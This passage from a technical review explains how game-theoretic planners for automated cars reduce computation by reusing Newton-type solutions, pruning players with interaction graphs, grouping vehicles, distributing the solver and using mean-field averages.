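| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.41667 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 1.41422 | 1.42969 |

After three iterations, the method that takes less computation is off by about 0.015, while Newton's method is off by 0.000002. If the game had changed less, so that the new answer satisfied $u^2 = 1.02$, both methods would be within a millionth after two iterations.

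Liu and Liu found the same pattern. When they minimised the potential for all the cars together, Newton's method was generally more accurate and the variant was faster. Both were much faster than the global search used as the reference. When the cars took turns responding, the two methods gave nearly the same plans, because each update involved only one car's controls and the second derivatives changed little.

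Taking turns also makes the linear systems smaller. Five cars with two acceleration components over ten steps have 100 controls in total, or 20 per car. If the matrices are dense, solving five systems of 20 equations takes 1/25 as many operations as solving one system of 100. At the average of about 2.5 sweeps, taking turns would need about a tenth as many operations as the single system. The planner needed more sweeps when the cars were in the middle of the intersection, so the saving was smallest there.

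The approach assumes that successive games are similar. Liu and Liu plan every 0.24 seconds, use linear equations of motion and compute the first plan with the slow global search, so the method still depends on that search to get started. To improve accuracy in the middle of the intersection, a planner could measure how much each iteration changes the plan and run more iterations when the changes are large.

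A leader-follower planner can reuse its previous solution in the same way, and the quasi-policy solver of Khan and colleagues already works by repeated Newton-like steps. But reuse is riskier here because a leader often does best at the edge of the range where its follower yields. If the leader's prediction of the follower is even slightly outdated, the follower may go instead of yielding.

### Leaving cars out of the game

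Most cars near a busy intersection hardly affect a given driver's decision, so Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, limit the number of players in the game. "Hierarchical" refers to a ranking of the surrounding traffic, and the players still choose simultaneously.

The automated car selects its players as follows:

1. Group road users whose paths through the intersection are parallel, such as several pedestrians on the same crossing.
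2. Find the groups whose paths cross the car's own path. These are its first-level neighbours.
3. From each group, keep the road user most likely to collide with the car, meaning the one whose arrival time at the crossing point is closest to the car's own.
4. Find the road users whose paths cross those of the first-level neighbours. These form the second level, and so on outwards.
5. Include as many complete levels as the computer can handle in the time available.

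The resulting interaction graph links each road user to those whose paths conflict with its own. In one example with 26 road users, the first two levels leave a game with four players. If each player can only go or yield, the number of joint actions falls from about 67 million to 16.

The planner can sometimes split the remaining game too. If the branches of the graph that start at two first-level neighbours share no road users, the planner can solve a separate game between the car and each branch, then take the more cautious answer. A six-player game with 64 joint actions might become two three-player games and one two-player game, with 20 joint actions in total.

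This method can account for another car being blocked, which pairwise games cannot. In a simulation, car 2 had priority over the automated car but had to wait for car 3, whose path didn't conflict with the automated car's. With the pairwise planner, the automated car yielded to car 2 unnecessarily. The three-player planner predicted that car 2 would have to wait, so the automated car went ahead.

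That extra efficiency depends on car 2's driver also noticing car 3. Liu, Wan and colleagues prove that the car's decision stays safe when it ignores distant levels, because the first level includes every road user whose path crosses its own. But the proof assumes that the costs already make every equilibrium safe for the players in the game. Grouping also assumes that a decision safe for the representative is safe for the whole group.

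In simulations with nine or ten vehicles, the planner made each decision in under 10 milliseconds. This is weak evidence of how well it scales, since even a ten-player game has only 1,024 joint actions when each player can only go or yield. Selecting fewer players would matter more if each had more actions to choose from. With five accelerations each, going from ten players to four cuts the number of joint actions from 9.8 million to 625.

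Zhang and colleagues go further in their merging planner and treat all the surrounding vehicles as one player, whose cost is the sum of the individual vehicles' costs. They justify this by assuming that the automated car directly interacts with at most one of these vehicles in each simulation of how the scene might unfold.

If the car aims for the gap in front of a particular vehicle, only that vehicle has to decide whether to make room. Ten vehicles that can each yield or assert themselves have 1,024 combinations of choices, but treating them as a group that makes a single choice reduces these to two. The grouped model can't represent a merge in which one driver makes room and the next closes the gap.

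Leader-follower planners can use all of these reductions, which help them more because removing a car from a chain also removes a level. The reductions can also do more harm if they remove a car that affects the decision. In the earlier ramp example, car 3's path conflicts with car 2's but not with car 1's, so car 3 is a second-level neighbour of car 1. Yet an impatient driver in car 3 made car 1 wait instead of merging. A planner that kept only first-level neighbours would have missed this effect.

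### Letting each car solve its own part

A potential game can be solved without a central computer. Bhatt and colleagues point out that each agent can solve its own copy of the single optimisation problem and carry out its part of the solution. This works if all the agents reach the same minimum. They acknowledge that the agents may need a way to agree on one equilibrium when there are several, and leave this to later work.

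*Distributed Potential iLQR* (2023) has each robot compute its own controls from the states of its neighbours, rather than solve a copy of the whole problem. It minimises a potential using methods from distributed predictive control, in which connected machines each plan their own part of a shared task.

If each car considers only itself and four neighbours, with 20 controls each, its problem has 100 controls whether there are ten cars on the road or a hundred. The work per car stays constant, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of cars. But neighbouring cars consider overlapping but different sets of cars, so their predictions can contradict each other, as in pairwise games. Larger neighbourhoods reduce these contradictions but require more computation.

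A leader-follower chain is harder to divide in this way. A follower can plan locally once it knows what the cars above it in the chain have committed to, but a leader must account for how every car below it will respond, including cars it may not be able to see.

### Replacing neighbours with an average

In a mean-field model, each car responds to the density or average speed of the traffic around it instead of to individual vehicles, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of cars. The solution is an average that results when every car makes its best response to that same average.

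The approximation assumes that one car has a negligible effect on the average. In the gap-sharing game, each car would then treat the total claimed space as fixed and want to claim more as long as any space remained. The only consistent solution is therefore a full gap in which each car claims $1/N$, whereas the exact Nash share is $1/(N+1)$. The approximate claim is 1% too large with 100 cars and 50% too large with two. In the two-car case, the approximation puts the cars bumper to bumper, while the exact solution leaves a third of the gap empty.

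Averaging also removes the individual gap sizes that determine whether a car can merge. Gaps of 2 and 48 metres have the same average as two gaps of 25 metres, but a car can't safely enter the 2-metre gap. Mean-field models are therefore better suited to studying flow, such as how drivers spread over lanes or routes, than to deciding whether a car should move over now. In the tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, the learned method that averaged each car's neighbours had a slightly higher collision rate than the one with simultaneous choices.

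A single car gains nothing by leading in such a model, because its commitment doesn't change the average. A leader must be able to affect the whole flow, like a road authority that sets tolls or speed limits. The drivers then act as one combined follower, and the authority only needs to know how the average responds to each of its choices.
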